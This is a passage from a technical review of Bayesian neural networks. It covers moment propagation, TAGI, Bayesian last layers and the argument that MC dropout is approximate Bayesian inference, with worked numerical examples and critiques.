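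The two draws give very different gradients, even with one weight. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) report in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that this kind of training can fail to converge properly even on simple test problems. They stabilise it by drawing samples in mirrored pairs, like the two above.

When training uses M batches of data, each batch's loss includes 1/M of the KL term, so the prior counts once per pass through the data. Adding a KL term to every example's loss, as the evidential losses do, would count the prior far too many times. Blundell and colleagues got good results by splitting the KL term unevenly, with about half on the first batch, half of the remainder on the second, and so on.

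They tested networks of up to 2.4 million weights on MNIST, and each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout. The largest network had a test error of 1.32%, against 1.36% with dropout and 1.88% with neither method. This result used a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian. With a single Gaussian as the prior, the error was 2.04%, worse than ordinary training, so the benefit depended on the prior. Many weights were also unnecessary. In a network taken from the end of training, setting to zero the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of mean to standard deviation raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

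A simulated task in which an agent decides whether to eat mushrooms tests the uncertainty itself, which error rates don't. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points, and eating a poisonous one loses 35 points half of the time. At each step, the agent draws a set of weights and takes the action that looks best under them, so it experiments more where its weights are uncertain. It explored from the start and soon chose almost perfectly, whereas an agent that always followed its single best estimate ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps.

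### One unit, worked through

Sampling reveals the spread of a unit's value only through repeated passes. Moment propagation calculates the mean and variance directly. Suppose weight i has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and the activation it multiplies has mean aᵢ and variance sᵢ. If all of these are independent, the unit's pre-activation (the weighted sum before the nonlinearity) has

mean M = Σᵢ mᵢaᵢ

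variance V = Σᵢ (vᵢaᵢ² + mᵢ²sᵢ + vᵢsᵢ)

Take a unit with exactly known inputs (1, 2), weight means (0.5, −0.2) and weight variances (0.04, 0.01). The input variances are zero, so only the first term of V remains:

M = 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1

V = 0.04 × 1² + 0.01 × 2² = 0.08

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then turns negative values into zero. With α = M/√V, and with Φ and φ standing for the cumulative probability and the density of the standard Gaussian, the output has

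mean A = MΦ(α) + √V φ(α)

variance S = (M² + V)Φ(α) + M√V φ(α) − A²

Here α is 0.354, Φ(α) is 0.638 and φ(α) is 0.375, which gives a mean of about 0.170 and a variance of about 0.039. An ordinary network with the same mean weights would output 0.1. The mean is higher because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

At the next layer, all three terms of the variance matter. If this output is multiplied by a weight with mean 1 and variance 0.25, the product has a variance of 0.056. Of this, 0.039 comes from the output's variance, 0.007 from the weight's variance, and 0.010 from the product of the two variances.

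The ReLU's output has a 36% chance of being exactly zero and otherwise follows the positive part of a Gaussian. Approximating this distribution by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives about 20% probability to negative values, which a ReLU can't produce. The error matters less in wide layers, because a sum of many roughly independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term.

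### Updating without sampling

Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, used these formulas for the forward pass, with an extra factor that keeps the scale independent of the layer's width. The pass ends with a Gaussian prediction, from which the algorithm computes Z, the probability density given to the observed outcome. The backward pass finds how log Z changes with the mean m and variance v of each weight, and then updates them:

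new m = m + v × ∂log Z/∂m

new v = v − v² × [(∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v]

If Z is exact, these rules give the exact posterior mean and variance for that weight. In the one-weight example, the derivatives are 0.5 and −0.125, so a single update gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. The method needs no learning rate, because the variance of each weight sets the size of its step.

However, the algorithm goes through the data many times and treats each pass as new evidence. After a second pass over the same observation, the weight in the example would have a variance of 1/3, as if there had been two observations. After 40 passes, the number used in the experiments, it would be 0.024 instead of 0.5. Hernández-Lobato and Adams acknowledge that too many passes make the variances too small. Expectation propagation, a related method, avoids this by removing an observation's old contribution before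 adding the new one, but it has to store a contribution for every observation.

The variances were still useful in their experiments. In one test, networks with ten hidden units started with 20 training examples and received nine more, one at a time. On a yacht hydrodynamics dataset, adding the examples with the highest predicted variance led to an average error of 4.06, compared with 5.39 for random examples. The reference method, HMC, had an error of 3.21 with examples chosen by variance and 4.64 with random ones, which is a similar gain. The gain was much smaller on some other datasets, and on one there was none.

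### Distributions other than Gaussians

Wang, Shi and Yeung (2016) extended moment propagation in *Natural-Parameter Networks* to other members of the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, gamma and Poisson distributions. A network for text can then use Poisson distributions, which describe counts, and a network with only positive quantities can use gamma distributions. Each layer computes a mean and a variance, then finds the member of the chosen family that matches them. The moments of the activation function's output must have a closed form. For example, if x has a gamma distribution with density proportional to xᶜ⁻¹exp(−dx), the function r(1 − exp(−τx)) has mean r(1 − (d/(d + τ))ᶜ).

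Ordinary backpropagation then trains the parameters of these distributions. For Gaussian regression, the loss is almost the Gaussian negative log-likelihood from the previous section, with the variance calculated from the weights. The model has no separate noise term, so the weight variances have to account for noise as well as ignorance. Suppose a single weight predicts n repeated outcomes whose noise variance is 1. The loss is lowest when the weight's variance is about 1, whatever n is, whereas the posterior variance would shrink in proportion to 1/n. Wang and colleagues allow an additional KL penalty towards a prior, but its influence fades as the data grow.

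On MNIST, their Gaussian version had an error of 1.25%, against 1.33% for dropout and 1.34% for Bayes by Backprop. These gaps are only eight or nine of the 10,000 test images, too few to rank the methods. The researchers also divided the test images into nine groups by predicted variance and found lower accuracy in the groups with higher variance. This shows that the variance helps identify which images the network is more likely to misclassify, but it doesn't establish the researchers' claim that the uncertainty is well calibrated.

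The variances also helped predict citations between documents. Wang and colleagues compressed each document into 50 numbers, each with a variance, and ranked the possible citations. On one dataset, the true citations had an average rank of 751 with the variances and 824 without them, where a lower rank is better.

### Replacing gradient descent

Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri (2020), in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, do without gradient descent altogether. Their method, TAGI, treats weights, activations and outputs as jointly Gaussian and updates them with the standard formulas for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another. For a weight with mean m and variance v, these are

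new m = m + (c/T)(y − predicted y)

new v = v − c²/T

where c is the covariance between the weight and the output, and T is the total variance of the output, including noise.

Suppose the worked unit has no ReLU and its output is the prediction. With a noise variance of 0.02, T is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and the weights' covariances with the prediction are 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. An observed outcome of 0.3 is 0.2 higher than predicted. The first weight's mean rises from 0.5 to 0.58 and its variance falls from 0.04 to 0.024. The second weight's mean rises from −0.2 to −0.16 and its variance falls from 0.01 to 0.006. In a deeper network, TAGI updates the output layer first, then uses each updated layer to update the one before it.

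To pass distributions through a nonlinearity, TAGI replaces the function with a straight line at the unit's mean. This can be badly wrong near the kink of a ReLU. If the pre-activation has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.08, the slope is 1 and the output keeps both values, although the correct ones are 0.170 and 0.039. With the same variance and a mean of −0.1, the slope is 0, so the output has zero mean and zero variance and the unit appears certain to be off. The correct values are about 0.070 and 0.017. Goulet and colleagues accept this risk because linearisation takes so little computation and their benchmark results remained competitive.

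In a test on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, HMC's uncertainty widened correctly outside the data, but TAGI's did not. Goulet and colleagues attribute this to approximating a posterior with many peaks by a single Gaussian. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues fitted the same kind of data with probabilistic backpropagation, which also uses one Gaussian per weight, and its variance did grow away from the data. TAGI also reuses its posterior as the prior for the next pass, so it counts examples repeatedly. A validation set determines when to stop, which was after 31 passes in this test.

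A follow-up, *Analytically Tractable Hidden-States Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), uses the updated activations that the earlier experiments discarded. Its applications include generating adversarial attacks (inputs altered to mislead a network) and optimising functions.

### What independence leaves out

TAGI normally stores a variance for each weight but no covariances between weights, so it loses any correlation between them. In the worked unit, observing an outcome near 0.3 for inputs (1, 2) gives a rough value for w₁ + 2w₂, but not for w₁ or w₂ separately. If w₁ is higher than expected, w₂ is probably lower, and their correlation is −0.67. The observation gives no information about w₁ − 2w₂, which the unit depends on at inputs (1, −2).

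| Belief about the weights | Variance of the prediction at (1, 2) | Variance of the prediction at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Exact posterior | 0.016 | 0.080 |
| Correct variances, no correlation | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Best mean-field fit by variational inference | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Probabilistic backpropagation and TAGI would produce the third row, and the fourth is the optimum for Bayes by Backprop. Both approximations overstate the uncertainty where there was an observation and understate it where there was none. The variational fit is narrower because the KL divergence is asymmetric. Mean-field posteriors can also miss in-between uncertainty, the extra uncertainty in a gap between two regions of data.

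Researchers disagree about whether ignoring correlations matters in large networks. Goulet and colleagues cite MacKay's 1992 finding that it works badly in small networks, and a 2020 study by Farquhar and colleagues that found no significant difference in deep ones. In the experiments by Goulet's group, strong correlations were widespread with five hidden units per layer but limited to a small fraction of pairs with 50 units per layer.

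But weak correlations can have a large combined effect. If 100 independent quantities each have variance 1 and someone observes their sum exactly, the correlation between any two becomes only about −0.01. Yet ignoring all these correlations raises the calculated variance of the sum from 0 to 99. So showing that most pairs are nearly uncorrelated is not enough to justify assuming independence. Farquhar and colleagues also measured the resulting predictions, which is stronger evidence.

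Treating activations as independent causes a similar error. If two units copy the same uncertain input and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is exactly zero. Moment propagation that assumes independent activations instead gives the result twice the input's variance. Goulet and colleagues tested this on a network that had learned a cubic curve almost perfectly, with noise added only to its input. Their estimate of the output uncertainty was close to correct only when they tracked covariances between activations.

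Keeping a covariance for every pair of weights is rarely practical. A network with 1.3 million weights has more than 800 billion distinct pairs. Le Folgoc and colleagues instead add a few shared directions of variation to the individual variances, which takes a small multiple of the original number of parameters. On a ten-weight regression with a known posterior, the KL divergence from the posterior to the approximation was 3.19 with individual variances alone (the mean-field fit), 1.70 with one shared direction, 4.25 with four and 0.84 with ten. With ten directions, the approximation could have matched the posterior exactly and reached a divergence of zero, so some of the error came from optimisation.

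### A network built from co-occurrence

Lansner and Ekeberg proposed an older design in 1989, the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN). Its activations represent probabilities that features or categories are present, and its weights come from how often units are active together. In the basic version, a category j receives the score

log pⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢ log( pᵢⱼ / (pᵢpⱼ) )

where xᵢ is the activity of input i, pᵢ and pⱼ are the frequencies of the input and the category, and pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur together. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives probabilities.

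Suppose a feature occurs in 20% of cases, a category in 10%, and both together in 6%. The weight between them is log(0.06 / (0.2 × 0.1)) = log 3, so seeing the feature raises the category's probability from 10% to 30%, as Bayes' rule requires. But the network, like a naive Bayes classifier, assumes that its inputs are independent within each category, so a second input that duplicates the first raises the probability to 62% even though it adds no information.

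The network estimates the frequencies from running averages, so learning requires no backpropagation. With an added hidden layer that learns without labels, the approach classifies about 98% of MNIST digits correctly. Researchers have also used it in detailed simulations of memory in the cortex. In the basic version, each weight is a single number. A frequency estimated from five cases produces the same weight as an equal frequency estimated from 5,000, so the network represents uncertainty about the category but not about its own weights. One variant, developed for data mining, adds confidence estimates to the weights.

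### Cost and scale

The sampling and moment-propagation designs all store about two numbers per weight. They differ more in computation and in the size of the networks researchers first tested them on.

| Design | Computation | Networks tested in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Training steps about twice as long as with dropout; one pass per sample for predictions | Up to 2.4 million weights |
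| Probabilistic backpropagation | Roughly three times one ordinary training run | 50 or 100 units per layer, up to four hidden layers (about 40,000 weights) |
| Natural-parameter networks | 18.3 seconds per pass through MNIST, against 6.4 for an ordinary network | About 1.3 million weights |
| TAGI | Grows in proportion to the number of weights | Small regression networks and an MNIST classifier |

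The figure for probabilistic backpropagation is an estimate. Hernández-Lobato and Adams report that it was about ten times faster than ordinary training on their largest dataset (515,345 examples). But the time for ordinary training included a search over 30 settings of its learning rate and other options, and probabilistic backpropagation doesn't need that search. The comparison for natural-parameter networks covers only one implementation.

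These networks are tiny by current standards, and moment propagation has not become common. The methods timeline in Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey lists Bayes by Backprop but none of the three moment-propagation designs. The most recent variational method in the timeline, from 2024, is Bayesian only in the last layer.

### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer keeps single values for all the weights except those of the final layer. The rest of the network turns an input x into a list of features h(x), and the output is a weighted sum of these features. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance r and a Gaussian prior with covariance C₀, the posterior of the last layer is exactly Gaussian, with covariance

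C = (C₀⁻¹ + (1/r) Σₙ hₙhₙᵀ)⁻¹

where the sum runs over the training examples. The variance of a new prediction is hᵀCh, plus r for the noise. If the inputs of the worked unit are the features, this formula gives the exact row of the table above, 0.016 at (1, 2) and 0.080 at (1, −2).

A last layer has few enough weights that keeping all their covariances is practical. With 800 features and one output, there are about 320,000 distinct variances and covariances. Prediction also needs only one pass through the network. For classification, the softmax prevents an exact solution. Variational Bayesian last layers, which Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore approximate the posterior by variational inference. Last-layer Laplace instead trains the network in the ordinary way, then fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the loss.

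Gillis and Trappenberg credit Kristiadi and colleagues (2020) with showing that a Bayesian last layer fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data. As with the uncertain slope in the first section, the spread of the logits grows with their mean, so the averaged probability levels off below 1.

However, the method doesn't model uncertainty about the features, so two inputs with the same features get the same variance, even if only one resembles the training data. If earlier layers have learned to discard whatever makes an input unusual, the last layer can't detect it.

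## What is the argument that dropout is approximate Bayesian inference?

Most of the designs in the previous section store extra parameters or replace the usual training procedure. Gal and Ghahramani argued that many existing networks need neither change, because training with dropout already fits an approximate posterior over the weights. If so, switching dropout off at prediction time discards a usable measure of uncertainty.

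### Earlier Bayesian interpretations

Hinton and colleagues had already compared dropout to averaging many thinned networks. In *Fast dropout training* (2013), Wang and Manning examined the objective that dropout implicitly optimises. Each unit adds up many terms that are randomly present or absent, so the sum is roughly Gaussian. They made training faster by sampling from a Gaussian, or integrating over it, instead of repeatedly drawing masks (random patterns of kept and dropped units). According to *ICML Highlight*, a commentary by the Princeton LIPS research group, they also showed that dropout in a one-layer network approximately maximises a lower bound on the evidence of a logistic regression model.

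Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian encourages dropout*, gave the mask a prior and a posterior, and treated the weights as fixed settings to optimise. His model has one unknown mask for the whole dataset, whereas the earlier work had a separate mask for every example. Suppose dropout removes a unit half the time, and each of two training examples has probability 0.8 with the unit and 0.2 without it. The evidence is ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34 with one shared mask and 0.5² = 0.25 with separate masks. Dropout training maximises the log-likelihood averaged over masks, here log 0.16, which is a lower bound on the log evidence in both cases.

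The training objective alone therefore doesn't determine which of the two models dropout approximates, but the models differ in whether data can reduce uncertainty about the mask. With a shared mask, it can, and after these two examples the posterior probability that the unit belongs in the network is already 0.94. Separate masks remain random however much data there is.

Maeda also used the bound to learn dropout rates. In a simulated classification problem, only 100 of 1,000 input features carried information about the label. When all features shared one learned rate, it fell to zero, which turns dropout off. With a separate rate for each feature, the informative features ended up with low rates, the others kept higher ones, and accuracy came closer to the theoretical limit.

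### From a Gaussian process to a network

Gal and Ghahramani start from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function k(x, x′) determines how closely the values at two inputs vary together. Suppose every value has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between the values at two nearby inputs is 0.8. Observing a value of 1 at the first input, without noise, changes the mean at the second to 0.8 and the variance to 0.36. At a distant input, where the covariance with the first is 0.1, the variance only falls to 0.99. When covariance falls with distance, as it does here, uncertainty grows with distance from the data. But computing the exact posterior for N examples takes time proportional to N³.

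Neal had shown in the 1990s that a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process. To reach finite networks, Gal and Ghahramani choose a covariance function that resembles a hidden layer. With g for the nonlinearity, it is

k(x, x′) = average over random w and b of g(w·x + b) g(w·x′ + b)

They then replace this average with an average over K random draws of w and b. This is the first approximation, and K becomes the number of hidden units. The next step is exact, because a Gaussian process with the K-draw covariance is the same as a network with K hidden units, scaled by 1/√K, whose output weights are independent Gaussians. For networks with several layers, they use a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one process into the next. They approximate the average in each later covariance function with a single draw.

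The result is a regression model in which the outcome is Gaussian, with mean ŷ(x, ω) and variance 1/τ, where ω stands for all the weight matrices, ŷ is the ordinary network output, and τ is the noise precision. The weights have Gaussian priors, so this is a Bayesian neural network, and the remaining task is to approximate its posterior.

The argument also works without the Gaussian process. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) start directly from a network with priors on its weights and derive the same dropout objective. This version also covers operations such as convolution, which may not have a Gaussian process equivalent.

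### Weight matrices with missing columns

The approximate posterior q is a distribution over matrices whose columns are randomly set to zero. For each layer,

W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts M, while p is fixed in advance. Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, so dropping 5% of units means p = 0.95. Setting column j of W to zero has the same effect as setting unit j in the layer below to zero, so drawing W from q is identical to applying dropout.

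The unit from the previous section, with inputs (1, 2) and weights (0.5, −0.2), has four possible outputs before its nonlinearity: 0.1 if dropout keeps both inputs, 0.5 if it keeps only the first, −0.4 if it keeps only the second, and 0 if it keeps neither. With p = 0.5 the four are equally likely, so the output has mean 0.05 and variance 0.1025.

Unlike Bayes by Backprop, this q needs no additional parameters. It also includes some correlation between weights, because dropping a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero. The masks of different units are independent.

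### From the divergence to the dropout loss

Gal and Ghahramani then minimise the KL divergence from q to the posterior. As for any variational method, this is exactly equivalent to minimising the negative ELBO:

−Σₙ (average over q of log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω)) + KL(q ‖ prior)

Averaging the log-likelihood over every mask is infeasible, but drawing one random mask for each of the N training examples gives a noisy, unbiased estimate (one that is correct on average). For regression, each example's negative log-likelihood equals (τ/2)(yₙ − ŷₙ)² plus a constant, where ŷₙ is the output with that example's mask. Ordinary dropout training computes the same squared error with the same kind of random mask.

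The prior term takes more work. A distribution that puts all its probability on a few exact values has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, as with the single-point estimate for the coin in the first section. Gal and Ghahramani therefore give each column a small amount of Gaussian noise. With probability p the column is centred on its value in M, otherwise on zero, and in both cases the noise has a small standard deviation s. The divergence from the prior still has no closed form, but they approximate it for wide layers as

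KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ (p l²/2) ‖M‖² + (terms that depend on s but not on M)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The length-scale l sets the width of the prior, which has standard deviation 1/l. For a fixed s the approximation is good, because the choice between two centres can change the entropy of a column by at most log 2, or about 0.69.

Ordinary dropout, however, requires s to go to zero, which makes the omitted terms grow without limit. Gal and Ghahramani reply that a computer has finite precision. If s is 10⁻³³, its logarithm is only about −76, the noise is effectively zero, and the omitted terms remain constant as M changes. They drop those terms, which is the most disputed step in the derivation.

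Dividing everything by τN gives

(1/N) Σₙ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + (p l² / 2Nτ) ‖M‖²

The usual loss for training with dropout is

(1/N) Σₙ ½(yₙ − ŷₙ)² + λ ‖W‖²

where λ is the weight decay, the strength of the common penalty on large weights. The two are the same if λ = p l²/(2Nτ), or equivalently

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

This last step is plain algebra. For classification, the softmax loss takes the place of the squared error and τ is 1.

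An existing network must meet a few conditions to fit the derivation. The penalty on the biases (the constants added to each unit's input) lacks the factor p, so using the same λ for weights and biases implies a different length-scale for each. Dropout must also come before every layer of weights. If it comes only before the last layers, as was common in image networks, the derivation treats the earlier weights as single values.

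### MC dropout

Predicting with this approximate posterior means averaging over masks. Gal and Ghahramani call the procedure Monte Carlo (MC) dropout:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay in the usual way.
2. For a new input, keep dropout on and run the network T times with fresh masks, giving outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T.
3. For regression, take the average of the outputs as the predictive mean.
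4. Take the variance of the outputs across the passes, plus 1/τ, as the predictive variance.
5. For classification, average the softmax probabilities instead, and read uncertainty from their entropy or from how often the passes disagree about the class.

The variance across passes represents epistemic uncertainty, and 1/τ represents noise in the outcome. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots, but they report that ten can give a reasonable estimate. The passes are independent, so with enough parallel hardware they can all run in the time of one.

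For a worked case, take p = 0.95, l = 0.01, N = 500 and λ = 0.000001. Then

τ = 0.95 × 0.0001 / (2 × 500 × 0.000001) = 0.095

and the noise variance 1/τ is about 10.5. Suppose five passes on a new input return 20, 22, 21, 25 and 22. Their mean is 22 and their variance is 2.8, so the predictive variance is about 13.3 and the standard deviation is about 3.65.

Almost four fifths of this variance comes from 1/τ, which is the same for every input. This term is proportional to λ, so doubling the weight decay doubles the assumed noise variance unless l changes too. In regression, MC dropout's uncertainty estimates are therefore only as good as the chosen noise level, and the masks determine only how the uncertainty varies from one input to another.

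The mean and variance also leave out much of the predictive distribution's shape, as Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge. With many masks, the distribution can have many peaks. To score a prediction, they average the density that each pass assigns to the true outcome and take the log. If the true value in the example is 24, the score is −2.39.

Gal and Ghahramani state that the dropout model is not calibrated. Its uncertainty depends on the prior and the nonlinearity, just as a Gaussian process's depends on its covariance function, and the scale of that uncertainty can change between datasets. They suggest comparing an input's uncertainty with the uncertainties on the training set. A standard deviation of 5 indicates relatively high uncertainty if most training points have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but relatively low uncertainty if most are between 10 and 15.

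Averaging over passes can also improve the prediction itself in image networks. In their companion paper on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, Gal and Ghahramani found that the usual shortcut of one pass with rescaled weights works poorly when dropout follows convolutional layers. Averaging 50 random passes fixed this, and they report considerably better accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with dropout after every layer than with the usual placement. Their masks are independent for each filter and each patch of the image, so a filter can be active in one place and zero in another during the same pass.

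### The first demonstrations

The early experiments compared MC dropout with ordinary networks and with the Bayesian methods of the time. In the first, Gal and Ghahramani used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and predicted values well beyond it. None of the models reproduced the seasonal cycle. At a marked point far from the data, the network with ordinary dropout predicted 0, the average of the centred data, with high confidence. MC dropout on the same network also missed the curve, but its uncertainty had grown, and so had the uncertainty of a Gaussian process fitted for comparison.

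With rectified linear units, the uncertainty kept increasing away from the data, but with the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large inputs, it stayed bounded. The researchers plotted the hyperbolic tangent network's uncertainty band at eight standard deviations instead of the usual two to make it visible. By the end of training, dropping 10% or 20% of the units gave almost the same uncertainty.

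In a second test, Gal and Ghahramani removed sections from the middle of a solar irradiance series. MC dropout's uncertainty rose in the missing sections, but less than the Gaussian process's, and they describe the network as overconfident there. They attribute this to variational inference's general tendency to understate uncertainty. The Gaussian process is only a rough standard for the network because it has a different covariance function, and later researchers compared MC dropout more directly with the network's own posterior.

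For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, with dropout only before the last layer, and tested it on 12 images of a handwritten 1 at increasing angles of rotation. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, the logits of the leading classes overlapped over 100 random passes, and the softmax output varied across almost its whole range. The example shows that repeated passes can reveal uncertainty, but one rotated digit can't show how often high uncertainty coincides with mistakes.

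### Ten regression datasets

The main quantitative evidence was a comparison on ten standard regression datasets, using Hernández-Lobato and Adams's set-up for probabilistic backpropagation. The networks had 50 hidden units and dropped either 5% or 0.5% of them, and the researchers averaged most results over 20 random splits of the data. The table gives the average test log-likelihood for five of the datasets, where higher is better. The last two columns come from an October 2016 update.

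| Dataset | Variational inference (Graves, 2011) | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout | MC dropout, ten times longer training | MC dropout, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 | −2.39 | −2.34 |
| Concrete Strength | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 | −2.94 | −2.82 |
| Energy Efficiency | −2.39 | −2.04 | −1.99 | −1.72 | −1.48 |
| Protein Structure | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 | −2.87 | −2.70 |
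| Yacht Hydrodynamics | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 | −1.38 | −1.37 |

MC dropout had the highest log-likelihood of the three original methods on all ten datasets. It had lower prediction error than probabilistic backpropagation on seven, equal error after rounding on two, and higher error on the yacht data. On Boston Housing, its log-likelihood was 0.11 higher than that of probabilistic backpropagation, or about 12% more probability density on a typical true outcome. The 0.11 difference is roughly one standard error if the two results are independent, so the consistency across datasets is stronger evidence than any single result.

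These scores are weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than they appear. Gal and Ghahramani chose the τ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data, then used the identity above to set the weight decay, so the constant part of the variance was tuned on the same kind of score used in the comparison. Repeating the Boston experiment without dropout gave −2.59, almost the same as probabilistic backpropagation. A single network with a well-chosen constant noise level therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the 2011 variational method, and dropout added 0.13. Some of that gain may come from more accurate predictions, since the error also fell from 3.07 to 2.97.

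The update also shows how much the results depended on the length of training. The researchers had kept the original runs short to match the running time of probabilistic backpropagation. With ten times as many passes through the data, the prediction error on Energy Efficiency fell from 1.66 to 1.09, and with two hidden layers it was 0.47. The researchers also corrected the standard errors for dropout, which an earlier version had overstated by a factor of 4.5.

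### Exploring with dropout

The last experiment used the uncertainty to choose actions. A simulated agent with nine simple eyes moved around a two-dimensional world, where red circles gave a reward and green circles a penalty. The standard agent followed its current best estimate most of the time and otherwise moved at random, doing so less often as training went on. The dropout agent drew one mask for each decision and took the action that looked best under it, much like the mushroom-eating agent in the previous section.

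After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard agent took 175. The dropout agent's progress seemed to stop after about 1,000 batches, which the researchers attribute to it still sampling its actions when the standard agent had stopped exploring. The test supports using dropout to explore early in training, but dropout also regularises the network, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of better exploration.

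### Gaussian dropout

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) reached a Bayesian interpretation by another route in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*. Dropout often divides the kept values by p, the probability of keeping a value, so that the average stays the same. This amounts to multiplying each value by noise with mean 1 and variance α = (1 − p)/p. Gaussian dropout uses Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, and earlier work had found that it performs as well as standard dropout or better.

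This noise is equivalent to uncertain weights. If the noise is independent for each weight, a weight with value θ becomes a Gaussian with mean θ and variance αθ². Dropping half the units gives α = 1, so each weight's standard deviation equals its magnitude. In the worked example above, the unit's output then has mean 0.1 and variance 0.41, the same as with binary dropout after rescaling. With p = 0.95, the standard deviation is about 23% of the weight's magnitude. A second version uses one noise value per unit, so all of the unit's outgoing weights vary together, as in ordinary dropout.

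To be variational inference, training must maximise an ELBO. Gaussian dropout on its own adjusts θ only to improve the fit, so the KL divergence from the prior must not depend on θ. Kingma and colleagues show that this requires a log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/|w|. Such a prior gives equal weight to the ranges 0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 and 1 to 10. Up to a constant, the divergence is then

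KL(q ‖ prior) = (average of log |w|) − (entropy of w)

Multiplying w by a constant adds the same amount to both terms, so the scale of w cancels and the divergence depends only on the relative noise α. Kingma and colleagues interpret the divergence as a limit on how many significant digits of each weight the network can store.

The two Bayesian accounts assign different priors to closely related procedures. Gal and Ghahramani use a Gaussian prior, which appears as weight decay, while Kingma and colleagues use a log-uniform prior, which does not penalise the size of the weights. The log-uniform prior is also improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and this later drew objections.

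The main practical gain was that α no longer had to be fixed. Because the ELBO includes a penalty that depends on α, training can learn a separate noise level for each layer, unit or weight. The penalty falls as α rises, by about 1.66 per weight between α = 0.053 (dropping 5%) and α = 1 (dropping half), so a weight stays precise only if precision improves the fit by more than the added penalty. The researchers capped α at 1 because larger values produced very noisy gradients and poor solutions that training could not easily leave.

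They also made training with uncertain weights much faster. Bayes by Backprop typically draws one set of weights for a whole batch, so the errors are correlated across examples. Drawing separate weights for every example fixes this but takes far more computation. The local reparameterisation trick instead draws each unit's pre-activation directly from its Gaussian, using the mean and variance formulas from the previous section. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. In their test, one pass through the data took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when drawing separate weights for every example.

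On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with learned noise levels classified at least as well as those with fixed levels. The gain was largest in small networks, which learned to use much less noise. The best results came from dividing the KL term by three, which prevented underfitting but meant that training no longer maximised the ELBO. The experiments measured classification error, gradient noise and speed, so they support the method as a regulariser but do not test its uncertainty estimates.

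## Does the mathematics of the dropout argument hold?

The objections to Gal and Ghahramani's derivation concern the steps that lead to its last line, and whether the resulting distribution behaves like a posterior. Nobody disputes the last line itself, which is the ordinary dropout loss. Ghahramani co-authored two of the critical papers, and Gal examined several weak points himself in *Deep Insights* (2016), a chapter of his doctoral thesis.

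### Points against a density

The dropout distribution q puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask. Any such set has probability zero under a Gaussian prior, and therefore under the posterior, because multiplying zero by a likelihood still gives zero. The KL divergence from q to the posterior is defined only if every set with zero probability under the posterior also has zero probability under q. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that dropout violates this condition for every setting of the weights, so the quantity that the derivation is supposed to minimise is undefined.

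Gal and Ghahramani avoided the problem by adding Gaussian noise with a tiny standard deviation s and dropping the terms that grow as s shrinks. Suppose a single weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and dropout keeps it with probability 0.9. The table gives the divergence from q to the prior when the kept weight is 2 and when it is 1.

| Noise s | KL, weight at 2 | KL, weight at 1 | Difference |
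|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.28 | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| 0.001 | 7.88 | 6.53 | 1.35 |
| 10⁻³³ | 76.96 | 75.61 | 1.35 |

The divergence grows without limit as the noise shrinks, but the difference between the two columns doesn't change, and training the weights depends only on such differences. *Deep Insights* acknowledges that the bound on the evidence loosens as s shrinks, reaching minus infinity at s = 0. Gal's thesis gives a second fix, which restricts both the prior and the dropout distribution to a shared grid of values.

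Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs lead to the same objective. In each case they subtract a term that grows as the noise shrinks or the grid becomes finer, but that is the same for all the dropout distributions being compared. What remains tends to

QKL(q, f) = Σ q(w) log( q(w) / f(w) )

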